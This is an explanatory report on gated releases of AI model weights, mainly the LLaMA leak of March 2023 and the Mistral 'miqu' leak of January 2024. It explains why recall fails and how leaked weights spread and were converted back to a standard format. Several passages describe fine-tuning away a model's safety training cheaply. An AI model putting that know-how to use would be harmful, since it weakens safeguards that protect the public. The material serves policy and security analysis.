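# Leaks of gated model weights and whether a restricted release can be recalled

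## Model weights, gated release and what a recall would have to do

In a gated release, the developer of an AI model lets only approved applicants download the model itself. This gives people more access than letting them use the model over the internet while it stays on the developer's machines, but less than publishing it for anyone to download. Developers choose a gated release when they want outside researchers or customers to work on the model directly but still want a say in who has it. Some models shared this way have leaked, including Meta's LLaMA, whose weights reached a file-sharing network within about a week in March 2023, and a Mistral AI model held by an early-access customer, which appeared online in January 2024. Anyone planning a gated release therefore has reason to ask beforehand whether they could recall it.

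### What weights are, and why a copy is enough

A gated release gives approved users a file of numbers, the model's weights. Modern AI models are neural networks, made of layers of simple processing units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit influences another. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes training as a process in which the model works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights until it makes fewer mistakes. Nobody writes the model's knowledge in by hand. Its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain requests are all stored in the same weights.

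To run a language model, a program turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with the weights, layer by layer, and uses the result to predict the next fragment of text. It adds that fragment to the text and repeats the process. The program is short, and free versions exist for most published designs. A person with the program and the weights can run the model without an account, a key or any contact with the company that made it.

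Model weights are far cheaper to copy than to produce, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his weblog that Inkling, which the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion parameters (here another word for weights) and learned from 45 trillion tokens, which are small units of text, image, audio and video. At two bytes per parameter, a common precision, the weights take up about two terabytes. They fit on one ordinary hard drive, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer them in a little over four hours.

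Running a model of that size is harder than storing it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, argues that the hardware and skill needed for the largest models concentrate the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. This barrier is real, but it can be lowered. Anyone with a working copy can rent the machines or make a quantized model, which stores each weight at lower precision. At half a byte per weight, Inkling would shrink to roughly 490 gigabytes. Tse and colleagues also note that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and repost the result for people who could not have done the work themselves.

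Someone who holds a model's weights can strip its safeguards cheaply by training it further. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of new examples, changes the weights and so changes the model's behaviour. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing. Thinking Machines reports in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, its July 2026 statement of release policy, that before releasing its Inkling model it fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests and tested those, because it could not count on refusals to survive once outsiders had the weights.

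### Who holds a copy, and what the developer can still do

Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, set out six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which later work still cites. The levels are: fully closed; gradual or staged release; hosted access through an app or web page; access through a cloud service or programming interface (an API, by which other software sends requests to the model); downloadable; and fully open, with training data and code included. The paper appeared a few weeks before the LLaMA leak. In a staged release, a developer can move through several of the other levels in turn. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that can apply to a hosted model or to a download. "Gated" can therefore describe hosted access, which the developer can end in an afternoon, or a download, which it may be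 unable to recall.

The options are clearer when sorted by who holds a copy. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the model, they write, the developer loses each of these controls "with respect to that copy". The table applies the main controls to five forms of access.

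| Form of access | Who holds a copy | Monitoring | Updating | Revoking | Shutting down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer | All use | Yes | Yes, for any employee | Yes |
| Hosted access | The developer | Every request | Yes, for all users at once | Yes, account by account | Yes |
| Partner-only weight access | The developer and a few named organisations | What the contract obliges the partner to report | Only if the partner installs the new version | By demanding deletion under the contract | Only with the partner's cooperation |
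| Gated release | The developer and every approved applicant | None by default | Only if each holder installs the new version | By refusing further downloads and demanding deletion under the licence | Only with every holder's cooperation |
| Public release | Anyone who downloads the file | None by default | Only if each holder chooses to | By closing the developer's own download page | No |

Even internal-only weights can be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Hosted access can include fine-tuning as well as chat. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker that lets customers fine-tune a model on the company's machines, using their own data and training methods, while the company can still monitor usage, maintain guardrails and cut customers off. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities can spread even from closed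 models through distillation, which trains a "student" model on a stronger model's answers. But the student is an imitation, and closing the service stops everyone from using the original model.

From partner-only access onward, at least one working copy runs on machines the developer does not control, and the developer has to rely on promises. A contract can require a partner to report usage, install updates and delete the file on request. A partner with a reputation to protect will probably comply, but nothing in the file enforces the contract. Promises are weaker still in a gated release, because there are more holders and the developer knows each of them less well. Toh and Jain credit their middle tier with "monitoring and revocation where gated", but that tier includes gated downloads as well as hosted access. By their own account of what a download does, revocation works only for hosted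 access.

Gates also differ in how much checking they involve. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that Hugging Face users often get through a gate by agreeing to share their username and email address with the model's author, though some models require more information or acceptance of specific terms. A form that admits everyone who fills it in gives the developer only a list of contacts, so for the purpose of recall it counts as public release. Here, "gated release" means that the developer approves or rejects applicants.

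Most writers place the loss of control later. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places it at the point where weights become publicly available, after which developers can no longer update filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down. Zhang mentions conditionally gated releases in a footnote but sets them aside to focus on the decision to release publicly. That is reasonable for a study of public releases, but it obscures the gap between two losses. The developer loses technical control over a copy when the first outsider downloads the file, but loses track of who holds copies only when the file spreads beyond the people it approved. Gated and partner-only access fall in that gap, where the developer can still contact every holder but cannot access their machines.

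### What recall means

Recall here means ending every unapproved party's ability to run the model. Taking down a link or a web page does not count if people who already have the file can still use it. Unapproved parties include strangers who obtained a leaked copy and former partners whose approval the developer has withdrawn. The developer would have to identify every such holder, get each of them to delete the weights or make them unusable, do the same for quantized and fine-tuned versions, and check that all this had been done. Checking may be the hardest part, because someone who shows an empty folder could still have a copy on another drive. Removing most of the copies is also not enough. A car manufacturer that repairs 95 percent of a faulty series has removed most of the danger, but a single surviving copy of a model's weights can be used to replace all the others by the next day.

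People who call a release irreversible may mean any of three things, and a release can be irreversible in one sense but not another.

The simplest claim about recall is that copies of the weights cannot be withdrawn. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to rescind access among five properties that distinguish openly available models from closed ones. Being unable to recall a model does not imply that it will cause damage, since the weights of a weak, harmless model are just as hard to collect as those of a dangerous one.

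Another claim is that the harm cannot be repaired. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that in AI "mistakes are not always reversible", which could apply to injuries as well as to leaked files. A hosted model can do lasting harm in a single day, even if it is taken offline that evening and every copy is accounted for. The harm from a leaked model may be repairable, for example if it helps criminals commit frauds that banks later refund.

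The last claim is about what would have happened without the leak. If comparable models are already free to download, or soon will be, a leak changes little even though nobody can undo it. Kapoor and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the danger from misuse that a model adds to what closed models and older technology already pose. In 2024 they found that existing research was insufficient to measure it for most kinds of misuse. Thinking Machines relied on marginal risk when it published Inkling. It called release irreversible but went ahead because, in its tests, the fine-tuned versions were no more dangerous than models anyone could already get. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases in risk can each look acceptable and still add up to a large one.

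A recall succeeds only if the developer can withdraw copies of the weights. A developer that relies on recall as a safeguard is assuming it can do this, and that assumption can be wrong even if the model turns out to be harmless. The decision to release a model also depends on what harm it could do and what the alternatives are.

Irreversibility also affects who should decide on a release. The case for a joint decision, which several developers or public bodies must take together before any of them acts, rests largely on it. A developer that regrets opening hosted access can close the service, so others lose relatively little by having had no vote. If the same developer regrets releasing the weights, it cannot undo the release, and everybody has to live with the model, including those who would have advised against it. Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a closed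 model can be opened later but an open one cannot be closed. Waiting therefore preserves both options, though researchers and defenders go without the model in the meantime. At present, no developer needs the agreement of others before releasing a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. When any one of many parties can act alone, somebody will tend to act too often, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. The UN panel suggests that quick, coordinated action on shared standards could prevent a race to the bottom, but it does not say which steps should require joint consent.

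### Public download and the gated case

There is little disagreement that a public release cannot be recalled. Bengio and colleagues write that once anyone can download the weights, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model. Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated people can still find the model if somebody has stored it or posted it elsewhere. Two years earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had also concluded that a developer can work with distribution channels to stop further downloads but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can pass from one computer to another even if the developer objects.

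These statements are about weights that were open to everyone, and they leave unanswered whether gated weights could be recalled. In their table of access levels, Bengio and colleagues list downloadable weights directly after fine-tuning over an API, with no row for partner-only or gated weights. They cover leaks and theft in a separate box on security, where they warn that stolen weights would carry risks similar to those of public ones, possibly without any of the mitigations, but they do not discuss getting the weights back.

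There is a case for treating gated release differently from unrestricted release. A developer with forty approved holders knows who they are, has their signed terms and, until one of them passes the file on, has a real prospect of getting every copy deleted. Tse and colleagues recommend controlled download for approved users partly because it avoids the full risk of unrestricted release. Solaiman, writing before LLaMA's gated release had tested the idea, was more doubtful. Solaiman called gating a download "unreliable as a technical mechanism" because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot fully monitor whether someone sends the weights to a colleague, although the gate is still some barrier. One such restriction had already failed by then. Stability AI had planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a time before releasing the weights, but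 they leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. A year after Solaiman, Kapoor and colleagues used LLaMA as their example, arguing that restrictions on who may use a model are so hard to enforce or verify that the weights "may effectively be available to the public".

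## How Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023

The LLaMA leak is the best-known failure of a gated release. Meta had said it would judge applicants one by one, but the weights leaked six or seven days after the release.

### The announcement and the gate

LLaMA began as a project called Genesis at Meta's research laboratory in Paris. According to The New York Times (2023), the scientists there wanted to publish it as open-source technology, which anyone could take and alter. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, fearing that people with bad intentions would use the model and that Meta would take the blame. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that an open approach could attract regulators already watching the company. Meta settled on a gated release, but it is unclear from the newspaper's report who proposed it or whether it was a compromise.

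Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), it described four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, and said it wanted outside researchers to study problems such as bias and false statements on models that needed less computing power than the largest ones. Although the announcement opened by saying that Meta was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, the licence allowed only non-commercial use, and Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, industry research laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society.

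Researchers applied for the weights through a Google form. According to a surviving copy of the instructions for Meta's *LLaMA* code, Meta then emailed each approved applicant a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server checks before sending a file. The applicant pasted the address into a short script called download.sh and ran it to download the weights. The server checked the code but not who was using it, so anyone with the address could download the files.

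The four models total 235,164,838,073 bytes, according to the file list in *llama-dl* (2023) by Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher known online as shawwn. That is 235 GB if a gigabyte means a billion bytes, or 219 GB if it means 2^30 bytes, as it does in many computer programs. The largest model takes up 131 billion bytes and the smallest 13.5 billion.

Nobody outside Meta knows how many people held the weights on the day of the leak. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and had soon received over 100,000 requests. The newspaper dated neither figure, so the 4,000 may include people approved after the leak. Some approved applicants may never have run the download script, while others may have put the files on a disk that their whole laboratory could read. The number of holders could have been well below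 4,000 or somewhat above it. If Meta approved 4,000 people in the first week, its staff cleared roughly 600 a day and are unlikely to have looked closely at each one.

### The torrent and the pull request

The leaker used BitTorrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. A torrent identifies the files by a digital fingerprint, and anyone who has finished downloading them can keep supplying them to others. To stop the sharing, Meta would have had to reach every computer that was supplying the files.

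Sources differ by a day on the date of the leak. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) dates the post on 4chan, an anonymous message board, to 3 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday, which was 3 March. But the most detailed account, Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, puts the post at about 9:45 on Thursday evening, Indian time. That was Thursday morning in the United States, so time zones do not explain the difference. The American outlets may have used the date when the link began to spread widely.

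According to Analytics India Magazine, a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent in a long-running thread where 4chan users tried out chatbots. The magazine mentions only the smallest and largest models, but Presser's file list, made within about two days, includes all four.

The link then appeared on Meta's own project page on GitHub, a software-sharing site where anyone can submit a pull request, which is a proposed change that the project's owner may accept or refuse. Someone submitted one titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", which would have added the torrent to LLaMA's official instructions. It included the address of Meta's application form, apparently to mock the approval process. A second pull request linked to another set of weights. Visitors could read both proposals whether or not Meta accepted them, so people could find the leaked weights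 through Meta's own page. 80 Level, a website for digital artists and game developers, relayed a claim, still unconfirmed, by Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, that the leaker had submitted the first pull request.

### The download link that Meta revoked

The leaker had left a personal download link in the torrent, and what happened to it shows how much of a leak a developer can undo. Presser (2023) gave this account in an interview with The Verge on 6 March and posted the full transcript. While waiting for the torrent, which would take more than 16 hours to download, he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the link Meta had emailed to the leaker, who had apparently pasted it into the script as instructed and then shared the whole folder.

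The address still worked, and Presser downloaded the whole set from Meta's server in 19 minutes, at up to 220 megabytes per second, compared with about 11 from the torrent. He published a script that let other people do the same. By then the address had been in a public torrent for about two days, and Presser was surprised that nobody else seemed to have noticed.

Within two hours of his announcement, the address stopped working. In an early version of *llama-dl*, Presser logged the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time, and dated entries nearby place this on Sunday 5 March. He was at a party, and went down to the basement to start copying the files to R2, Cloudflare's storage service. Most such services charge for every gigabyte downloaded, which can make a large model expensive to give away, but R2 does not. Presser remembered the job taking 90 minutes, but he logged the new version of the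 script as ready at 3:58 a.m., 75 minutes after he logged the closure.

From then on, Presser's script fetched the weights from Cloudflare at about 40 megabytes per second, which was slower than Meta's server but several times faster than the torrent. Presser said his announcement had more than 140,000 views and that he assumed thousands of people had downloaded the models, though he had no count.

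Meta could shut down only what ran on its own server. Closing the address ended downloads from Meta but did not affect the torrent, the copy on Presser's machine, or the copies other people had made in the preceding two hours. One of those copies was enough to replace the download service Meta had withdrawn.

Acting sooner would have made little difference. If Meta had found and cancelled the address within an hour of the 4chan post, people would have lost the faster download, but they could still have got the full set from the torrent in about six hours at the speed Presser measured. Meta could have contained this leak by cancelling the address only if it had done so before the leaker used it, when it had no reason to suspect anything.

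This account comes largely from Presser, who was proud of his part in it. His log and the published script support the order of events. Presser inferred that Meta closed the address deliberately, and the company does not appear to have given its own version. An automatic limit on downloads would have looked the same from outside, and neither would have affected the existing copies.

Presser wrote in *llama-dl* that using a private link intended for someone else might be illegal, but that Meta would risk its reputation among researchers if it went after people for trying something it advertised as "open source". Meta had not used that phrase in its announcement, but it had referred to open science and a public release. When a developer describes a gated release this way, people are more likely to feel entitled to the weights, and the developer will find it harder to object when they take them.

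### Authentication and Meta's response

Outsiders confirmed that the leaked weights were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the leaked version with the one Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched. The files Presser had taken from Meta's server were also identical to those in the torrent. When he gave them to a torrent program, which checks files against the torrent's fingerprint before sharing them, it began sharing them immediately.

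Meta would not discuss the leak's authenticity or origin with The Verge. It gave several news organisations a statement saying that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness and that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", though by then anyone could download the model. In a longer version, quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023), Meta added that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models, including OPT-175B. Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak. The company was also sending copyright notices to websites that hosted the files, which suggests the files were real.

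Meta did not change its approach at first. On 6 March, it said it would keep releasing its AI tools to approved researchers, as Nellis reported for Reuters in *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*. Two days later, Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would also keep its open research practices.

Meta kept its application process after the leak, so researchers who respected the licence still had to apply and wait, while people who ignored it could download the weights at once. Chris Meserole, who directed an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all" because it was relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that ignoring people's good-faith attempts to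 share technology would make it harder for them to release anything.

### The search for the leaker

The leaker has never been publicly identified by name.

Coverage from March 2023 identifies the leaker only by the username "llamanon", and Meta does not appear to have said whether it looked for them. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left a unique identifier in the files, which gave Meta a good lead, but that Meta seemed to have taken no action in the days that followed. Presser thought the leaker was probably an approved outsider, not a Meta employee. He said he would be "shocked" if Meta did not search its list of download links for the one in the torrent.

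Such a match would have identified an approved account but not proved who posted the files, since the applicant could have forwarded the email or lost control of the inbox. Tracing can deter future leakers and help a developer identify whom to cut off from future models, but it cannot recover weights that thousands of strangers already have.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, three months after the leak, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Blumenthal and Hawley (2023) put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that the full model had appeared on BitTorrent "regrettably, but predictably". They thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely, and that it appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of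 the risk beforehand. Meta had restricted the release, but the senators judged the restrictions by what they thought they were likely to achieve, and called the release "unrestrained and permissive".

Their first question was the one that matters most to anyone planning a gated release. They asked what assessments Meta had made, before it gave researchers the model, of how likely the weights were to reach anyone else and what would follow if they did. They also asked:

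- how many researchers Meta had approved, and by what criteria;
- which technical and administrative safeguards it had used against onward spread, and which others it had contemplated;
- whom it had consulted about this risk, inside and outside the company, and how it had reached its decision;
- how it had weighed the risk against the benefit to safety research.

The senators also asked how Meta had tracked the model's spread and use after the leak, and whether the leak had changed its policies on sharing. They asked whether Meta had considered hosted access, either through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines, and in what cases it thought researchers needed the full model. They also asked whether Meta had any guidelines for withholding a model from the public, what it had done in training to prevent abuse, and whether it had used its customers' data. They set a deadline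 of 15 June for answers.

Meta does not appear to have published a reply, though it may have replied privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting that week. At a subcommittee hearing on 25 July, Blumenthal recalled the letter and said that Meta had put out the first version of LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk", but he did not mention an answer, according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of that hearing, lists no submission from Meta in its contents.

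The New York Times reported that Meta's lawyers and policy staff had discussed the danger of open release, and that executives had heard their objections. The reporting does not mention anyone outside the company having a say, or show that anyone estimated the chance of an approved researcher passing the weights on. A company can debate public release at length and choose restricted access as the safer course without considering how long the restriction will last.

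At the July hearing, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the senators that a mechanism was needed to recall or modify systems when their safety tests turned out to have been wrong. He later said that once a model is released in an uncontrolled manner, "it's entirely out of your hands", so such a mechanism could work only while the developer still controls the model. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, said that many consumers had done nothing when a product was recalled. People with leaked weights have even less reason to cooperate, because a misused model, unlike most faulty products, mainly endangers people other than its user.

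### Llama 2 and the change of policy

Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023, a week before that hearing. It made the weights available to the public free of charge and allowed many commercial uses. Meta relied on rules about what people could do with the model instead of judging who should have it. Confino (2023), in Fortune, described a "boilerplate" acceptable use policy that prohibited criminal activity and warfare, among other things.

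Meta kept the request form for Llama 2. Its instructions told users to apply on its website and warned that download links would expire after 24 hours and a certain number of downloads. A link like the one Presser found would probably have expired by the time he tried it. Expiring links make it harder to share access, but they do nothing about the larger problem of files that someone has already downloaded. Llama 2 was in effect a public release with a registration form, since the instructions also told users who wanted the models through Hugging Face that they would receive access within one or two days, as if approval were routine.

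Meta kept to this approach with later models, up to Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta could respond to the leak by publishing its next model because it was willing to let the public have that model. A developer that gates a model because it considers the model too dangerous to publish could not respond to a leak this way.

### Did the leak cause the open release?

A common explanation is that the leak pushed Meta into opening Llama 2. The timing fits, and the explanation is plausible. VentureBeat noted that the leak gave developers around the world full access to a model of this quality for the first time. The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI and plans to keep it that way* (2023) credits the "half-published, half-leaked" LLaMA with starting an open-source movement. Inside Meta, what the lawyers had feared had already happened, which may have made it harder for them to argue for keeping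 the next model closed.

But the push for openness began before the leak. The Paris team had wanted to open the model before Meta announced it. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued that open code would attract outside developers and help Meta catch up with its rivals. When Zuckerberg introduced LLaMA, he called Meta "committed to this open model of research," as BigDATAwire reported in *Meta Releases LLaMA Foundation Language Models to Researchers* (2023). He was then talking about sharing with researchers, however.

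Meta's actions over the following months also suggest that it did not suddenly change its position on open release. In March it defended its approval process and tried to have copies of the weights removed. According to Analytics India Magazine, an interviewer later asked Zuckerberg whether he would open a version as good as the best from OpenAI or Google. He made no promise and pointed out that Meta had plenty of technology it had not opened. In June, VentureBeat relayed reports that Meta was planning a commercial release despite the senators' inquiry.

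Commercial strategy explains Meta's decision to release Llama 2 openly at least as well as the leak does. LeCun said in a New York Times feature, which the NZ Herald reprinted, that "the platform that will win will be the open one." Meta was behind OpenAI and Google, and it stood to gain if developers built on its models. The leak may have brought the open release forward, or helped its supporters win the argument by showing how much developers wanted such a model, though the 100,000 requests for access were also evidence of that demand. None of the accounts from inside Meta gives the leak as the reason for the decision, and the evidence does not show that it caused the release.

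## How a customer's copy of a Mistral model leaked in January 2024

Mistral AI, a start-up in Paris, had given the weights of one of its models to a few early-access customers. This partner-only weight access was much narrower than the release of LLaMA. An employee of one of those customers leaked the weights almost eleven months after the LLaMA leak.

### The upload and Mensch's confirmation

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. According to VentureBeat, an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to it that day. The uploader said almost nothing about the model except that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

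The prompt format and the name made people suspect Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, asked on LinkedIn whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized". The model was also surprisingly good. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that it matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early user tests. In some it beat Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through hosted access. On one benchmark, only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher.

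Some users thought Mistral had leaked its own model as a publicity stunt. The company had a history of unusual releases. As Willison noted, it had launched Mixtral the month before by tweeting a torrent link with no explanation.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation on 31 January, about three days after the upload. He wrote on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. He did not name the employee or the customer, or say whether the employee was "Miqu Dev". It is unclear when Mistral first learned of the leak.

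### What the customer had

Mensch said that Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. This probably means that Mistral started with Meta's weights and continued training them on its own data, which costs much less than training from scratch. The training finished on the day Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

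The leaked files are consistent with this account. The uploader's page, miqudev's *miqu-1-70b*, lists three quantized versions, at roughly two, four and five bits per weight. The 4-bit file is 41.4 GB and the 5-bit file is 48.8 GB. TheBloke's earlier page, *Llama 2 70B*, lists Meta's model in the same two formats at 41.42 and 48.75 GB. The close match suggests that the two models have the same design, but it cannot prove that Mistral started from Meta's weights.

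Many users still believed they had Mistral Medium. The software company Second State (2024) called the leaked model Mistral Medium even while quoting Mensch's post. One user's results on MT-bench, a test of conversation, put miqu just behind Mistral Medium. An older model from the same company, trained on similar data, could easily score that close, so the result is consistent with Mensch's account. Mensch had a commercial reason, though, to play down what had leaked.

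Mensch did not explain why the customer needed the weights. Some businesses want to run a model on their own machines so confidential data never leaves them, and a quantized model makes this cheaper.

### How users rebuilt a standard model

The leaked files were in GGUF, a format designed for running models on ordinary computers. Most fine-tuning software expected PyTorch files with each weight stored in 16 bits. Users converted the leaked files to that format within about two days.

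It helps to know how the 5-bit file stores a weight. As TheBloke describes the format, the weights are in blocks of 32, and each block has its own scale and minimum. For each weight, the file holds only a whole number from 0 to 31. A program recovers an approximate weight with a simple formula:

weight ≈ minimum + scale × stored number

Suppose a block has a minimum of −0.04 and a scale of 0.0025, and one of the original weights was 0.0108. The nearest available number is 20, which gives back 0.0100, a rounding error of 0.0008. Including the scales and minimums, the format uses 5.5 bits per weight, about a third of the usual 16.

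The user 152334H, in *miqu-1-70b-sf*, reversed this process in three steps:

1. **Expanding the numbers.** 152334H took the 5-bit file, the most precise of the three, calculated every weight and saved the results in 16 bits.
2. **Rearranging them.** The two formats arrange some of the model's tables of weights differently, so 152334H had to put the numbers back in the order that PyTorch software expects.
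3. **Comparing the outputs.** 152334H gave the original file and the converted model the same prompt, a request for flowery prose about a catgirl. The answers were identical for the first 22 words and then diverged. 152334H judged that they matched "roughly (but not entirely)".

Small differences in how two programs round their calculations can change one word of the output, and every later word depends on it, so the divergence does not mean the conversion failed.

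152334H wrote that an earlier attempt, alpindale's *miqu-1-70b-pytorch*, had some of the numbers in the wrong order. Its weights took up only 48.8 GB, the same as the 5-bit file. In distantquant's thread *Improved quant*, a commenter asked why, since a full 16-bit version should be about 140 GB. The hosting company Featherless dates 152334H's version, *miqu-1-70b-sf*, to 30 January, the day before Mensch confirmed the leak.

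The conversion changed the format but could not restore the lost precision. In the example above, the converted file would store 0.0100 with more digits, but no one could tell from the leaked files that the weight had once been 0.0108. The loss may have mattered little in practice, since TheBloke rates the quality loss of the 5-bit format as very low, but only Mistral and anyone else with the full-precision weights could have measured it for this model.

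The table compares the leaked files with the conversion. The memory figures for the leaked files follow TheBloke's estimates for Llama 2, which add 2.5 GB to each file's size and assume the computer uses no graphics chip.

| Version | File size | Memory needed | Quality, by TheBloke's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked 2-bit file | 25.5 GB | About 28 GB | Significant loss |
| Leaked 4-bit file | 41.4 GB | About 44 GB | Balanced |
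| Leaked 5-bit file | 48.8 GB | About 51 GB | Very low loss |
| 152334H's 16-bit conversion | About 138 GB | More than 138 GB | No better than the 5-bit file |

A desktop computer with 64 GB of memory could therefore run any of the leaked files, though slowly. Downloading the largest would take less than seven minutes on a one-gigabit connection. Second State ran the model on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer. It also found that the 2-bit file correctly answered a trick question about apples that Mistral 7B got wrong, an encouraging result but not a thorough test. The 16-bit version needed much more hardware. 152334H warned that users might need many graphics chips, and the command for one benchmark spread the work over eight.

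People began fine-tuning the model almost immediately. Two hobbyists made *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) in a quick experimental run, and Featherless dates the model to 31 January. A more ambitious version, ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full*, followed on 6 February. Its developer used software that can train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights fixed. This takes far less memory than retraining the whole model.

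Featherless lists the second model, ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full* (2024), with a score of 85.09 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and describes it as the first model with downloadable weights to beat GPT-4 on that test. The improvement did not extend to Hugging Face's leaderboard, which averaged six other tests. Senku scored 75.44 there, slightly below the 76.59 of the conversion it came from.

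Other users built larger models without any training. *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, for example, consists of three overlapping stretches of the original's 80 layers, stacked to make 120. 152334H added a "NOMERGE" licence to the converted weights to try to stop people from combining them with other models. Hugging Face later listed 50 merges of that version, along with 25 fine-tuned models, 13 adapters and 14 new quantized copies. Some of the merges may be older than the licence or have had permission, but 152334H had no obvious way to stop the others.

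### Mistral's response

Mensch proposed an edit to the uploader's page, titled "Might consider attribution", but did not publicly ask anyone to take the model down. The page's history shows that the edit changed the model's description and went into the page, although VentureBeat described it as a comment. The Decoder took the suggestion as a joke and wrote that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the files. Meta, by contrast, had sent copyright notices to websites that hosted LLaMA.

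Some users were more concerned than Mistral. After Mensch's post, one opened a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)* on the model's page, arguing that Hugging Face should remove the model unless the uploader explained where it came from. Most of the replies were hostile. One person said they would upload the files again if they disappeared, and another said they were sharing them by torrent. On 7 February, BarraHome reported 152334H's version as stolen from Mistral in a separate complaint, also titled *Ethical issue(s)*, then closed it the same day.

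The original page stayed up for at least fourteen months, and miqudev still listed all three files there in April 2025. Hugging Face may have removed it since, but people could still get other versions of the model in 2026. Featherless offered 152334H's conversion in June, and Hugging Face hosted *miqu 1 103b GGUF* in August, on a page that credits the "leaked model" and recommends Mistral's newer, official models. The user wolfram warned on the page for another merge that it was based on a leaked asset and had no licence.

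The watermark does not appear to have revealed the leak's source to the public. A watermark can show which customer received a copy if the developer marks each copy differently, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had done this. He knew the leaker worked for a customer, but he could have learned this from the watermark, the customer or the leaker. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder named the customer, and Mistral announced no penalty.

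Mistral had several possible reasons to be relaxed about the leak. The model was old, the company was already promising a better one, and the leak brought it much favourable attention. Mistral also had a reputation for openness to protect, and by May 2026 it had published the weights of a later Medium model, *Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B*. A developer that had restricted a model because of what criminals could do with it would have none of these reasons, except perhaps that the model was old.

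Mistral never demanded that the leaked model be removed, so the case is a weak test of what determined suppression could achieve. A demand on 29 January might have come before 152334H published the conversion. It would have been too late to reach everyone who had downloaded the model, and some of them would probably have reposted the files, as they had threatened. Fewer casual users might have found the model once it was gone from the main platforms, but nobody knows how many copies would have stayed in circulation.

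### A few customers compared with thousands of applicants

Mistral's restrictions on access look much stronger than Meta's. Meta approved up to 4,000 researchers through an online form, while Mensch spoke of "a few selected customers". Mistral knew these companies and presumably had contracts with them, though it has not published the terms. The customers also risked more than an academic who had filled in a form, because a company that leaks a supplier's product could lose that supplier and be sued.

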